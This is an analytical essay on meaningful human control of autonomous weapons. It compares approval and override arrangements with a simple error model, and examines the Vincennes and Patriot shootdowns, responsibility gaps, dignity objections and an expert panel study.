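The display should show which mode the system is in, because a crew that wrongly believes its battery is in manual mode will see no need to intervene. It should also show when the system is reaching its limits and help the operator take over by hand. A good stop control would work on one target at a time. If operators can only shut down the whole battery, they cannot spare one doubtful aircraft without also dropping the defence against every real missile.

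Information on the screen helps only if the operator can make sense of it. UNIDIR distinguishes between perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. An operator usually needs to do all three to justify a stop command. For example, a radar operator may perceive a dot, comprehend that it is an airliner on a scheduled route, and project that it will pass overhead.

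The USS *Vincennes* shows how a display can interfere with human control. As Bode and Watts recount, the ship first tracked the Iranian airliner under the number 4474. Aegis then automatically changed the number to 4131 to match the one used by a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*. The old number went to an American attack plane that was landing on a carrier. The captain of the *Vincennes* did not know about the change. The captain of the *Sides* had the same radar data and did not fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane.

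UNIDIR blames a badly designed interface and says that the *Vincennes* crew trusted Aegis too much. Kahn and colleagues say the crew trusted it too little. Bode and Watts blame the complicated interaction between crew and machine, which fits the episode with the track numbers better than either diagnosis, because a number that had moved to a different plane could mislead the crew however much or little they trusted Aegis. The Navy later changed the displays after a seven-year research project.

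Simplifying the display may not help. UNIDIR reports that many specialists think a tidy screen hides a system's complexity without reducing it. Giving operators more evidence may be more useful. Thales, which makes the short-range Crotale system, says that an infrared camera lets operators tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, whereas radar shows only that something is there. Thales has an interest in selling the camera, but its reasoning is sound if the operator has time to look at the picture.

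### Sharkey's objection and the case of incoming missiles

Noel Sharkey considers level 4 of his scale, where the red-light arrangement falls, unacceptable for a psychological reason and a legal one (*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, 2018).

A short veto period encourages automation bias because it leaves time only for fast, automatic thinking, not slow deliberation. Automatic thinking suppresses doubt, invents explanations, accepts suggestions and ignores missing evidence. Sharkey gives the example of a man firing a rifle, who looks like a fighter until a wider view shows a wolf going after his goats. His example from combat is the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which he dates to 2004.

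His legal reason is that an attack that goes ahead unless a human intervenes "undermines" the presumptions in the laws of war that protect civilians. He doesn't name a rule, but he probably means the one in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Under that rule, doubt should prevent an attack. A red-light arrangement comes close to reversing the presumption in practice, because the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing while trying to resolve a doubt.

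The psychological reason weakens as the veto window grows, but Sharkey's definition of level 4 gives the human only "restricted time to veto". The legal reason applies whether the operator has six seconds or ten minutes. A designer could address it by programming the weapon to hold fire in doubtful cases, but this works only if the software assigns high uncertainty to the cases a person would doubt. A program built without examples of goatherds may classify one with great confidence.

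Sharkey does not support the green-light arrangement either. Because of automation bias, he also rejects level 3, where a human approves a target that the program has selected. He accepts level 2, where the human chooses from a list of targets, only if the human deliberates about them.

The strongest argument against his view is the case of a ship under attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had observed the jet for an hour, and the captain had decided not to engage it. Once a missile is in the air, a crew that delays is likely to be hit. The presumption also doesn't protect a missile, because a missile is not a civilian. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to remain within meaningful human control. The United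 States exempts supervised defences of this kind from part of its approval procedure.

Bode and Watts report that the Campaign gave three grounds for its view: these systems work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions and not people, and a human can override them. The first two grounds provide nearly all the support for that view. With a response time of six seconds, the override adds very little, so a government that cites it to defend such a weapon is relying on its weakest argument.

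The reply also depends on the assumption that the object is a missile. After the attack on the *Stark*, the United States loosened its rules of engagement in the Gulf so that captains could fire sooner, and fourteen months later the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner. Speed is of some help in telling missiles from airliners. No airliner in service flies at 800 metres per second, so an object moving that fast, which leaves no time for checking, is very unlikely to be carrying passengers. An object at 300 metres per second is not much faster than an airliner, but in the worked example it leaves the crew a full minute, enough for a human to approve the shot instead of just not stopping it. However, the missiles that hit the *Stark* flew at roughly that speed, and because they skim the sea, a ship's radar may not detect them until they are much closer than 24 km.

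## Which errors each arrangement prevents and which it causes

A weapon and its operator can err by attacking something they should have left alone or by failing to attack something they should have hit. A green-light arrangement usually leads to fewer wrongful attacks and more missed targets than a red-light arrangement. The size of the difference depends mainly on how often the operator reaches a decision in time.

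### A simple model

Suppose a drone makes *n* nominations, and a share *w* of them is wrong. The operator reaches a judgment in time with probability *q*. An operator who is still unsure when time runs out counts as not having reached one. When the operator does reach a judgment, they reject a wrong nomination with probability *d* and a right one with probability *f*.

Under a green-light arrangement, a wrong nomination leads to an attack only if the operator judges it in time and fails to reject it, so the expected number of wrongful attacks is *nwq*(1 − *d*). Under a red-light arrangement, a wrong nomination leads to an attack unless the operator judges it in time and rejects it, so the expected number is *nw*(1 − *qd*).

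When a nomination is right, a green-light drone attacks only if the operator approves in time, so the force loses *n*(1 − *w*)(1 − *q*(1 − *f*)) rightful attacks. With a red-light drone, the force loses only the *n*(1 − *w*)*qf* rightful attacks that the operator mistakenly stops.

In this invented example, the drone makes 100 nominations, of which 5 are wrong. The operator judges 70 in time, and rejects 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones.

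| Expected number per 100 nominations | Green light | Red light |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful attacks | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Rightful attacks lost | about 35 | about 7 |

In this example, the green-light arrangement prevents 1.5 wrongful attacks and gives up 28.5 rightful ones.

### Where the two arrangements break even

The two drones act differently only on the 30 nominations that the operator does not judge in time. For the other 70, both do what the operator decides. Of the 30, on average 1.5 are wrong and 28.5 are right. A green-light drone attacks none of the 30, while a red-light drone attacks them all.

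The choice therefore depends on whether it is better to attack all the unjudged nominations or none of them. If *w* is the share of nominations that are wrong, *A* is the harm from a wrongful attack and *B* is the harm from losing a rightful one, the green-light arrangement does better when *wA* is greater than (1 − *w*)*B*. If 5 per cent of nominations are wrong, *A* must be more than 19 times *B* (0.95 ÷ 0.05). The threshold is 99 times if 1 per cent are wrong and 4 times if 20 per cent are.

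This rule does not depend on the operator's skill, because an operator who recognises more timber lorries prevents the same number of wrongful attacks under either arrangement. The operator's speed matters only because it determines how many nominations go unjudged.

Engineers use similar reasoning when they decide how much evidence a machine needs before it labels something a target. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give the standard formula, which requires stronger evidence when targets are rare or when a wrongful attack would be worse. If designers weigh the possible outcomes as the force does and set the threshold correctly, every nomination is already worth attacking on the software's evidence alone. The green-light arrangement drops nominations that no one has judged, but in this case attacking them would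 always be better.

A force can still have good reasons to choose a green-light arrangement. It may care more about civilian deaths than the designers did, or doubt their estimate of the error rate, especially in a place where nobody has tested the software. It may also have set the software to nominate doubtful objects because a person will check them. In that case, switching the drone to red light without raising its threshold would be a serious mistake.

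### What the simple model leaves out

The rule assumes that the nominations the operator judges and those the operator doesn't reach are equally likely to be wrong. In practice, nominations based on confusing images probably take longer to judge and are more often wrong. If 15 per cent of the unjudged nominations are wrong, the break-even figure falls from 19 to about 6. If the operator starts with the most doubtful nominations, the remaining ones may be wrong less often than average. If 2 per cent of them are wrong, the figure rises to 49.

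In the model, the operator also has the same speed and judgment under both arrangements, but a green-light operator with a long queue may approve prompts almost automatically. If this operator answers every prompt in time but rejects only 20 per cent of the wrong nominations, there are 4 wrongful attacks per 100 nominations, compared with 2.2 for the red-light operator in the first example. A green-light operator who answers every prompt must reject more than 56 per cent of the wrong nominations to cause fewer wrongful attacks than that red-light operator.

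A short veto window can make the red-light arrangement much worse too. If the operator judges only 30 per cent of nominations in time, and still recognises 80 per cent of the wrong ones among those, wrongful attacks rise from 2.2 to 3.8.

A lost attack may also be only a delayed one, although a ship's crew has no later chance to stop an incoming missile. Suppose that four out of five launchers that escape today are easy to find and attack tomorrow, and that the delay does no harm. The average harm from a lost attack then falls to a fifth, and the break-even figure falls from 19 to about 4.

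Many ethicists deny that the harm of a wrongful attack can be weighed against the harm of a missed one. They may hold that killing a civilian wrongs someone and sparing a launcher does not, so no number of destroyed launchers can compensate for the death. This objection is strongest when missing an attack means losing only a military advantage. It is weaker when the launcher is about to fire on a town, because people may die whichever error the force makes. Refusing to accept any risk of a wrongful attack would also rule out ordinary weapons, all of which sometimes hit the wrong people.

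Someone who rejects the trade can still use the model to count wrongful attacks and set a limit on them. A limit of one per 100 nominations would allow the green-light arrangement in the first example but not the red-light one, regardless of how many launchers escaped.

### Experiments with consent and exception

Researchers have compared the two arrangements under their older names, management by consent and management by exception, and have not found either to be clearly better.

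In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had individual operators control up to four simulated drones manually, by consent or by exception. According to Cummings and Mitchell, consent produced the best performance and situation awareness, but a follow-up study in 2004 found no difference. Cummings and Mitchell also point out that these studies did not separate the automation of flying, navigation and the mission itself. Evidence that consent works better for route changes would not prove that it works better for attacks.

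Their own experiment kept flying and navigation the same and varied only the help with the mission. In the version that fired unless the participant objected, a warning box appeared up to 30 seconds before each shot. Participants with this version did best on questions about what was happening at the time, although the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.084). They were no better at predicting what would happen next, which a supervisor must do to stop an attack in time.

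Cummings and Mitchell saw evidence of automation bias in this group's strikes on cancelled targets. They advised against management by exception where releasing a weapon by mistake would have very serious consequences. Their results support this advice only weakly, because the participants who did everything by hand also struck more cancelled targets than those with the two intermediate versions, and too much trust in automatic firing cannot explain the manual group's errors.

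Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied only consent. They asked 30 airline pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either between the goals in an instruction or in the way the automation carried it out. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, so they let the automation proceed. They missed more conflicts when they were short of time, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. A drone operator might approve a new flight path without realising that the drone would also arm its warhead.

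In the model's terms, time pressure reduces both the number and the quality of the judgments people make. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty in predicting its behaviour. They did not test management by exception, so we cannot tell from their results whether it would have been better or worse.

Research on airliner cockpits also suggests that moving people from action to supervision changes which errors they make. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a review of this research, reports that automation reduced wrong control actions but increased failures to intervene. In one simulator study it cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed an error because the page was cluttered. A red-light arrangement is especially vulnerable to failures to intervene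 because each one lets a wrong attack go ahead.

Supervisors also have to choose when to intervene. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this dilemma with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers, who worked under the rules of a planned system in which controllers would manage only exceptions. A drone operator who intervenes early has little evidence and may stop a rightful attack, while one who waits for a clearer picture may recognise the lorry too late to stop the drone. The speed and accuracy of the operator's judgments are therefore linked, although the simple model treats them as separate.

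### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down two allied aircraft. The first, on 23 March, was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident report, the battery's computer mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. On this account people decided to launch, so the battery was effectively in a green-light arrangement. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later described Patriot's operation in the war as largely automatic and said that operators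 had learned in training to trust the software.

The second aircraft was a U.S. Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot battery shot down on 2 April, killing the pilot. According to CNA (2018), an American research organisation that works for the Navy, two F/A-18s were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. An American early-warning plane was tracking them as friendly, but the Patriot system listed them as unknown and had not matched its tracks with the early-warning plane's. It then misclassified the leading F/A-18 as a ballistic missile heading for the area the battery was defending.

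The operator ordered the firing units to switch to "operate" mode without first examining the track. A few seconds later, according to CNA, the system attacked automatically. CNA also says the computer's classification made the aircraft eligible for attack "pending operator approval". The two descriptions are compatible if the order to change modes served as the approval. In practice, the battery was then in a red-light arrangement with a veto window of a few seconds.

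The two crews had different roles, but both relied on a wrong classification and had little independent information or did not use it. An operator in that position rejects almost no wrong nominations, so if the operator also answers quickly, a green-light arrangement allows almost as many wrongful attacks as a red-light one. A longer veto window would have helped the second crew only if they had used it to look at the track or call someone who knew the aircraft was friendly.

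CNA identifies several earlier opportunities to prevent the second shootdown. Planners could have set up corridors for returning aircraft. The early-warning plane's crew could have worked with the battery towards a shared picture of the airspace, and the Patriot operators could have compared the available data with their own and contacted a higher headquarters. Corridors would mainly have reduced wrong nominations, while the other measures would have helped the operator recognise a wrong nomination.

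Similar failures occur without automatic firing. In February 2010, U.S. helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, causing 23 civilian casualties. Analysts watching drone video had reported children, but the drone's crew did not tell the ground troops who had to decide on the attack. The helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people running from the vehicles in the bright clothes that Afghan women often wear. CNA attributes about half of the civilian casualties that U.S. forces caused in Afghanistan to mistaken identity, and argues that a person's control over the final shot cannot reliably prevent such errors.

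CNA selected its cases as examples of mistakes, so they do not show how often people prevented a wrongful attack by withholding approval or using a veto.

### Measuring how much the human contributes

A person can have the final decision over every attack and still have very little influence on which objects the weapon attacks. Douer and Meyer call their measure of this influence "responsibility", but they mean causal contribution, not blame. Their formula is:

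Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*Z*)

Here *Y* is the software's label for an object, "target" or "not a target", and *Z* is whether the weapon attacks it. *H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain result has zero. *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about whether the weapon will attack, and *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. In the model, only the human can account for this remaining uncertainty.

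For example, suppose the software labels half of all objects as targets, and the operator follows each label nine times out of ten. The uncertainty is one bit before the label is known and about 0.47 bits afterwards, so the operator's contribution is 47 per cent. If the operator follows each label 99 times out of 100, the contribution falls to 8 per cent.

Douer and Meyer calculated how much a perfectly rational operator would contribute when using a weapon that classifies objects automatically. They assumed that the operator had independent information and knew how accurate the software was. They measured the ability to tell targets from other objects by sensitivity, the distance in standard deviations between the average readings for targets and non-targets. The operator's contribution fell below 20 per cent when the software's sensitivity was more than twice the operator's, and was close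 to zero when it was more than three times the operator's.

In this example, a fifth of the objects were targets, and a wrongful attack counted only two-thirds as much as a missed target. Few people would accept that weighting if the other objects might be civilians. Douer and Meyer report that changing these values did not alter their conclusions as long as the operator and designers agreed on them.

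The operator contributes more when the operator and the software require different amounts of evidence for an attack. With software three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's contribution was below 10 per cent if their thresholds were similar, and between 40 and 50 per cent if they differed by more than a factor of ten. So an operator who worries much more about civilians than the designers did has a reason to overrule even very good software.

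Douer and Meyer also conclude that the human can contribute as much under a green-light arrangement as under a red-light one. They reach this result because they ignore time, in effect assuming that the operator always decides before the deadline.

Their formula gives a different result for the first example, which has a deadline. Suppose the drone's 100 nominations come from 1,000 objects and it never attacks the other 900. The operator's contribution is then about 29 per cent under the green-light arrangement and 10 per cent under the red-light one. But much of the higher figure comes from nominations that expired before the operator had judged them. If the operator judged every nomination in time, both figures would be about 13 per cent, so a green-light operator could lower their score by becoming more diligent.

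The formula has this defect because it measures how far attacks depart from the software's labels, not whether the departures are sensible. An operator who ignored the labels and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent. One who carefully checked every object and found that the software was always right would score zero, even though that operator would have stopped any wrong attack. A low score is a useful warning that an operator may have little to add, but a high score does not establish meaningful human control.

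*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the measure in two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with help from an automatic system. The measure's predictions correlated strongly with how much participants actually contributed and with how much they felt they had contributed. The main exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They relied on it too little, so they contributed more than predicted and probably made more mistakes.

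## The moral risks and the contextual factors that change them

Counts of wrongful and lost attacks do not cover everything people fear from autonomous weapons. Many critics think a weapon that hits only lawful targets may still wrong the people it kills. When a weapon hits the wrong target, there may be nobody to blame. *Warfare* lists accountability gaps, compliance with just war practices and qualms about machines taking human lives as main issues. A fourth risk, failing to protect people under attack, is often a reason to loosen human control rather than tighten it.

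### Killing people whom the law protects

The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Software may break these rules in cases where a person would not. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini cite image-recognition programs that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles when testers tried to fool them. They argue that a weapon with a better average record than soldiers could still make disastrous mistakes that a person would have caught.

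The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case for autonomous weapons. He argues that a machine feels no fear, anger or frustration, and that its designers can program it to hold fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. If such weapons killed fewer civilians, refusing to use them would lead to avoidable deaths. But Arkin also saw "daunting problems" in getting machines to tell targets from everything else, and did not take success for granted. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) adds that a weapon's precision protects nobody if the information about the target is wrong, and that claims of lower risk to civilians still lack evidence.

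Arkin could be right about averages while Amoroso and Tamburrini are right about particular cases. If people and machines make different mistakes, a person who checks nominations can catch some of the machine's errors even when the machine is better overall. Both approval and override can therefore reduce this risk, and approval reduces it further when the operator runs out of time. Neither helps when the operator and the machine make the same mistake, for example because both rely on a false report that a house is empty.

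### Leaving nobody answerable

Suppose the drone looking for rocket launchers destroys an ambulance. A court must generally find intent or knowledge to convict someone of a war crime. The commander did not know the drone would attack an ambulance, and the programmers could not have tested it on every road, so there may be no one to hold responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss two philosophers who think the gap is smaller than it looks. Susanne Burri argues that a conscientious commander uses such a weapon only where they know enough to be sure the harm will be permissible, and that a commander who uses it elsewhere is to blame for what follows. Johannes Himmelreich holds that commanders control an outcome if they can give an order that would produce it in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur without that order.

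Both replies depend on how well the commander can predict the battlefield. Israel's Harpy NG, a loitering munition, can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. In that time the enemy may move a radar next to a school, so the situation no longer resembles the one the commander had in mind. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that in cluttered, fast-changing places commanders could plausibly plead that they did not and could not know.

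Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, proposes that institutions assign accountability in advance. Civil liability, criminal liability, career damage and public blame can fall on different people. For example, the manufacturer might compensate the victims while the commander loses a promotion. To find a fair division, Smith borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls and asks which rules people would accept if they didn't know whether they would be the executive, the general or the young lieutenant who launches the weapon.

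This scheme would ensure that somebody pays, but it is less clear that anybody would be guilty. Amoroso and Tamburrini object to a related proposal for the state to pay for all damage regardless of fault, because compensation repairs harm but does not condemn a wrong as criminal punishment does. Smith keeps criminal liability for some people, but a fair court would still need proof of what they knew.

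Requiring an operator to approve each attack reduces the responsibility gap by identifying a person who chose to attack that target. But if the operator lacked the information or time to choose well, they are unfairly made a scapegoat. Approval may also weaken the operator's own sense of responsibility, because people can come to treat the computer as a legitimate authority. Mary Cummings calls this effect a "moral buffer".

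With an override, the operator is responsible for failing to act, which is reasonable only if they could have recognised the error and stopped it. Smith describes a drone that clears a room ahead of soldiers and, in a split second, shoots a person it has classified as a combatant. No commander could reliably intervene in time, so blame for a mistake has to go to the people who chose, tested or deployed the drone.

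### Letting a machine decide who dies

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that people targeted by machines "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". On this view, how a person dies matters as well as whether they die. A soldier who finds a lawful target can still choose to spare it, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks whenever a target matches the description it was given. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that nobody, in a fundamental sense, then decides whether the target should live or die.

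*Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* (Dean, 2022) sets out the usual reply, that artillery and cruise missiles should then be equally unacceptable. Defenders of autonomous weapons add that sparing civilians also respects human dignity. The ICRC answers the comparison with cruise missiles by noting that their users intend to hit a specific target at a specific time, while the user of an autonomous weapon knows only a description of the target and the area and period in which a strike could happen. This answer works less well for artillery fired at a whole area, where the gunners may never know who was there.

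Burri compares the weapon to a lion, which does not disrespect its prey by killing it. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that she reduces a decision about a human life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. A simpler objection is that people send the weapon, unlike the lion, and those people may show disrespect for the person it kills.

Sparrow also argues that widespread revulsion at these weapons is a reason not to use them, because what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. In a 2021 survey for Human Rights Watch, about 61 per cent of respondents opposed the weapons, and two-thirds of those opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill. Dean calls this weak evidence of revulsion, but grants for the sake of argument that revulsion is widespread. He imagines an enemy whose religion holds that copper contaminates the soul. An army should avoid copper bullets if others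 work as well, but not if copper would end the war sooner with much less suffering. The analogy shows that saving lives can outweigh a convention, but it leaves open whether autonomous weapons would save lives.

The philosopher Leonard Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, treats the concern about dignity as a reason to restrict the weapons rather than prohibit them. *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* says that, on most accounts, dignity requires a human to be the final link in the chain that leads to a death, so one possible restriction is to require that link. A green-light arrangement with a separate approval for the engagement provides it, as long as the operator thinks about the decision. Under a red-light arrangement, an operator who studies the target and deliberately lets the attack continue has arguably decided too. But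 the attack would also have continued if the operator had been asleep, so the arrangement cannot guarantee that anyone decided.

### Failing to protect people under attack

If a force rules out a robot because it doesn't allow enough human control under all conditions, soldiers may have to face enemy fire in its place. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) asks whether that is moral. The same question applies when civilians in a town remain under rocket attack while a drone that might stop it waits for human approval.

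The ICRC answers that remote-controlled weapons also keep soldiers out of danger. The duty to protect soldiers therefore supports autonomous targeting only where people cannot react fast enough, as in missile defence. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), studies suggest that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems instead of troops. Over time, a weapon that protects people in one battle might therefore contribute to more battles, although a crew facing an incoming missile still needs protection.

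Approval raises the risk of failing to protect people, while override adds little to it.

### Three roles for the human

Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three roles that a human must always fill from the first three risks. As a "fail-safe actor", the human prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. As an "accountability attractor", the human has enough control for a court to hold them criminally responsible. As a "moral agency enactor", the human ensures that a person makes the decisions that affect other people's lives, bodies and property.

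An override can fill the fail-safe role if the veto window is long enough for the operator to recognise a mistake. It fills the accountability role only for errors that the operator could have stopped. It is weakest in the moral agency role, because an operator who doesn't veto an attack may have decided to allow it or may have made no decision at all. Amoroso and Tamburrini nevertheless think an override may be enough for purely defensive weapons that shoot down shells and missiles. This is consistent with their argument, because destroying a shell in flight involves no decision to kill anyone.

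None of the three roles addresses the risk of failing to protect. Amoroso and Tamburrini base the roles on duties, and consider arguments from consequences less relevant to what human control should involve. A force could therefore have people filling all three roles and still lose a town that a faster weapon would have saved.

### The target and the people nearby

The ICRC considers the type of target perhaps the most important contextual factor. The objection from dignity applies most directly to weapons aimed at people. These weapons are also more likely to kill unlawfully, because a person's status can change in seconds, for example when a soldier drops a rifle, collapses or raises both hands. The ICRC finds it highly doubtful that anyone could program a weapon to identify "enemy combatants" at all.

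Targeting objects removes the problem only if they are empty. A weapon that targets tanks also kills their crews. Incoming missiles and uncrewed equipment are the clearest cases of targets that are only objects.

When civilians are present, an autonomous weapon is more likely to kill protected people, either because the software mistakes them for targets or because they are close to a correctly aimed explosion. For this reason, some specialists regard autonomous weapons used against submarines in the deep sea as more acceptable than similar weapons used near a populated coast. The absence of civilians does not, however, reduce the moral risk to the dignity of the submarine's crew.

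### Soldiers who are out of the fight

Even with no civilians nearby, a weapon may encounter soldiers it must not attack. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects anyone who is *hors de combat* ("out of combat"), which means they are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are too badly hurt or ill to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

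In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, Umbrello and Wood (2021) argue that whether soldiers are hors de combat, or out of combat, depends on what each side can do to the other. They imagine a brigade of tanks in the First Gulf War that meets an Iraqi platoon in the desert. The Iraqis have rifles, which cannot hurt a tank, and apparently no radio to call for help. No civilians or friendly infantry are near. They contend that the platoon is powerless and therefore hors de combat, so the tank crews may drive on, disarm the Iraqis or take them prisoner, but may not simply kill them.

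A platoon that cannot harm tanks is a lawful target if foot soldiers are travelling with them, because it can kill the soldiers, even though it is no better able to defend itself against the tanks. The same argument applies to autonomous weapons. Suppose an autonomous Reaper drone on its way to attack an insurgent leader passes over a company of fighters who cannot harm it. The drone should arguably not attack the fighters if it is flying alone, but it may do so if it is protecting a team of Navy SEALs on the ground.

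This reading of the law is open to dispute because it seems to protect soldiers on a supply train far from the front, whom an enemy may legally attack. Umbrello and Wood admit that they have no direct response to this objection, and say only that the law is not fully coherent here anyway, since it protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in barracks. They also accept that people can reasonably disagree about when one side is in the other's power.

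A more modest version of their point is harder to reject. A target's status can change while the picture on the screen stays the same. A green-light operator who sees only the fighters in the hills cannot know whether the SEALs are within the fighters' range. In a city such as Mosul, an armed enemy may be a lawful target during the assault but in the attackers' power after the city falls, and districts may change hands from day to day.

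Umbrello and Wood want commanders to be able to change a weapon's targeting rules quickly. Approving or vetoing individual nominations is a poor substitute, because if the rules are out of date, a green-light operator has to keep rejecting nominations that the drone should never have made, and a red-light operator has to veto each one before the drone attacks.

### Defence, attack and time pressure

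The risk of failing to protect people is higher in defence, because somebody is already in danger and the enemy controls the timing. An attacking force can more often wait. But defensive weapons can still harm people. A sentry gun on a border shoots people, and the ICRC reports warnings that forces may later use defensive weapons to attack.

Time pressure raises the risk of failing to protect when the weapon has to wait for a human. It also raises the risk of killing protected people, because the human has less time to notice a mistake. The ICRC points out that if the weapon reacts faster than any person can, a supervisor may be able to switch it off only after the first wrongful attack. This may be tolerable if that attack only wastes a few shells over open ground, but not if it hits an airliner.

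### Area, duration and predictability

The longer a weapon operates and the larger the area it covers, the less its user knows about what it will encounter. The ICRC contrasts a ten-minute flight with a two-day loiter. The longer mission raises the risk of killing protected people, because the scene has more time to change, and widens the responsibility gap, because the commander could foresee less of what happened. Anti-personnel landmines are the extreme case, because they stay active indefinitely unless they have a device that disables them, and the people who laid them cannot control who steps on them.

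Supervisors also become less vigilant during long missions, which *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) links to boredom and lack of engagement. Unless fresh operators take over, human override can therefore become less dependable as the original plan goes out of date.

An unpredictable weapon creates similar problems even on a short mission. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that tests cannot reveal every behaviour and that accuracy can decline after deployment. If the software keeps learning, the ICRC adds, earlier tests no longer show how it will behave. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* says that nobody can judge a weapon's reliability without considering who uses it and where. The philosopher Seumas Miller nevertheless argues that even self-learning weapons may be morally acceptable under some restricted conditions.

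Requiring an operator's approval (a green light) suits an unpredictable weapon better than relying on an override (a red light), because a confused operator can prevent an attack by withholding approval. Greater predictability reduces the risk of unlawful killing and the risk that nobody will be answerable. It does not address the risk to dignity, since even a perfectly reliable weapon could leave the decision to attack enemy soldiers to a machine.

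### Broken links and deceptive enemies

A broken radio link raises the risk of failing to protect people under a green-light arrangement, and of killing protected people under a red-light arrangement that has no safeguard. If the red-light system kills them, only those who planned and launched the mission remain responsible. The problem is worst under water, where constant communication may not be feasible. Approval and override are therefore hard to provide in the deep sea, although there are also few civilians to protect there.

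An enemy can also deceive the weapon. A launcher disguised as a timber lorry may escape, and its rockets may then hit a town. An enemy could give a bus the outline of a launcher to provoke an attack on civilians. A trick that works on one drone will probably work on every drone with the same software. People and programs tend to make different mistakes, so a human with enough time may recognise a trick that fools the software.

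The enemy may then try to use up the operator's time with decoys. If there are fifty along the road, a green-light operator may examine the real launcher too late. A red-light drone would attack decoys the operator had not yet examined, along with anyone standing next to them.

### How the factors combine

These factors cannot simply be added up. Suppose a weapon mistakes one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles or vessels for a target. It would encounter one civilian vessel a day in one area of sea and 600 civilian vehicles an hour in one part of a city. The table shows the expected number of wrong nominations in these invented cases.

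| | Ten-minute mission | Two-day mission |
|---|---|---|
| Empty sea | 0.000007 | 0.002 |
| City | 0.1 | 28.8 |

The longer mission multiplies the expected number of wrong nominations by 288 in both places. That comes to one in about 500 missions at sea and about 29 in a single mission over the city. A rule that limited every mission to ten minutes would rule out fairly safe patrols at sea and still allow one wrong nomination every ten missions over the city. The real difference between the two places could be larger, because a city also changes more over two days than an empty sea.

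Time pressure makes waiting for approval more harmful, which favours an override, but it also leaves the human less able to use one. When there are only seconds to decide, the choice between requiring approval and allowing an override depends largely on how well the weapon performs without human help.

If a missile is flying at 800 metres per second towards a ship on the open sea, the ship's weapon has probably identified it correctly, and waiting may kill the crew. Waiting may also lead to deaths when a drone over a crowded market detects a man raising a rifle, but the man may be a police officer, and firing may kill the people around him. Even if both operators have the same number of seconds, relying on an override is much easier to defend on the ship because of the target and the surroundings.

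### How a panel of experts ranked the options

Verdiesen and Dignum (2022), in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, studied how people weigh such risks in one situation. An armed autonomous aircraft protects soldiers who are clearing a road of improvised bombs. It detects movement behind a large rock 300 metres from them. The researchers offered six options:

| Option | What the aircraft detects | What it does |
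|---|---|---|
| A | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Warns the soldiers and does nothing more |
| B | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Asks permission to attack |
| C | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Attacks automatically |
| D | Three armed members of an opposing group, identified by their faces with 99 per cent confidence | Attacks automatically |
| E | The same three people, with the same confidence | Tells the commander and asks permission to attack |
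| F | – | None of the above is acceptable |

The researchers invited 33 specialists, of whom 14 took part in two online panels and 12 gave usable answers. They included military personnel, researchers, policymakers and people from industry and a non-governmental organisation. They listed an advantage and a disadvantage of each option and ranked all six from most to least acceptable. After discussing the values at stake, they ranked the options again.

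The first combined ranking was A, B, E, C, D, F. The second only swapped C and D. In both, the panel preferred a warning to an attack with permission, preferred an attack with permission to an automatic one, and ranked rejecting all the options last. Verdiesen and Dignum think the discussion may have caused the change, although most participants said they had not changed their order or had not meant to. With 12 people and no comparison group, one swap between neighbouring options is weak evidence for any conclusion.

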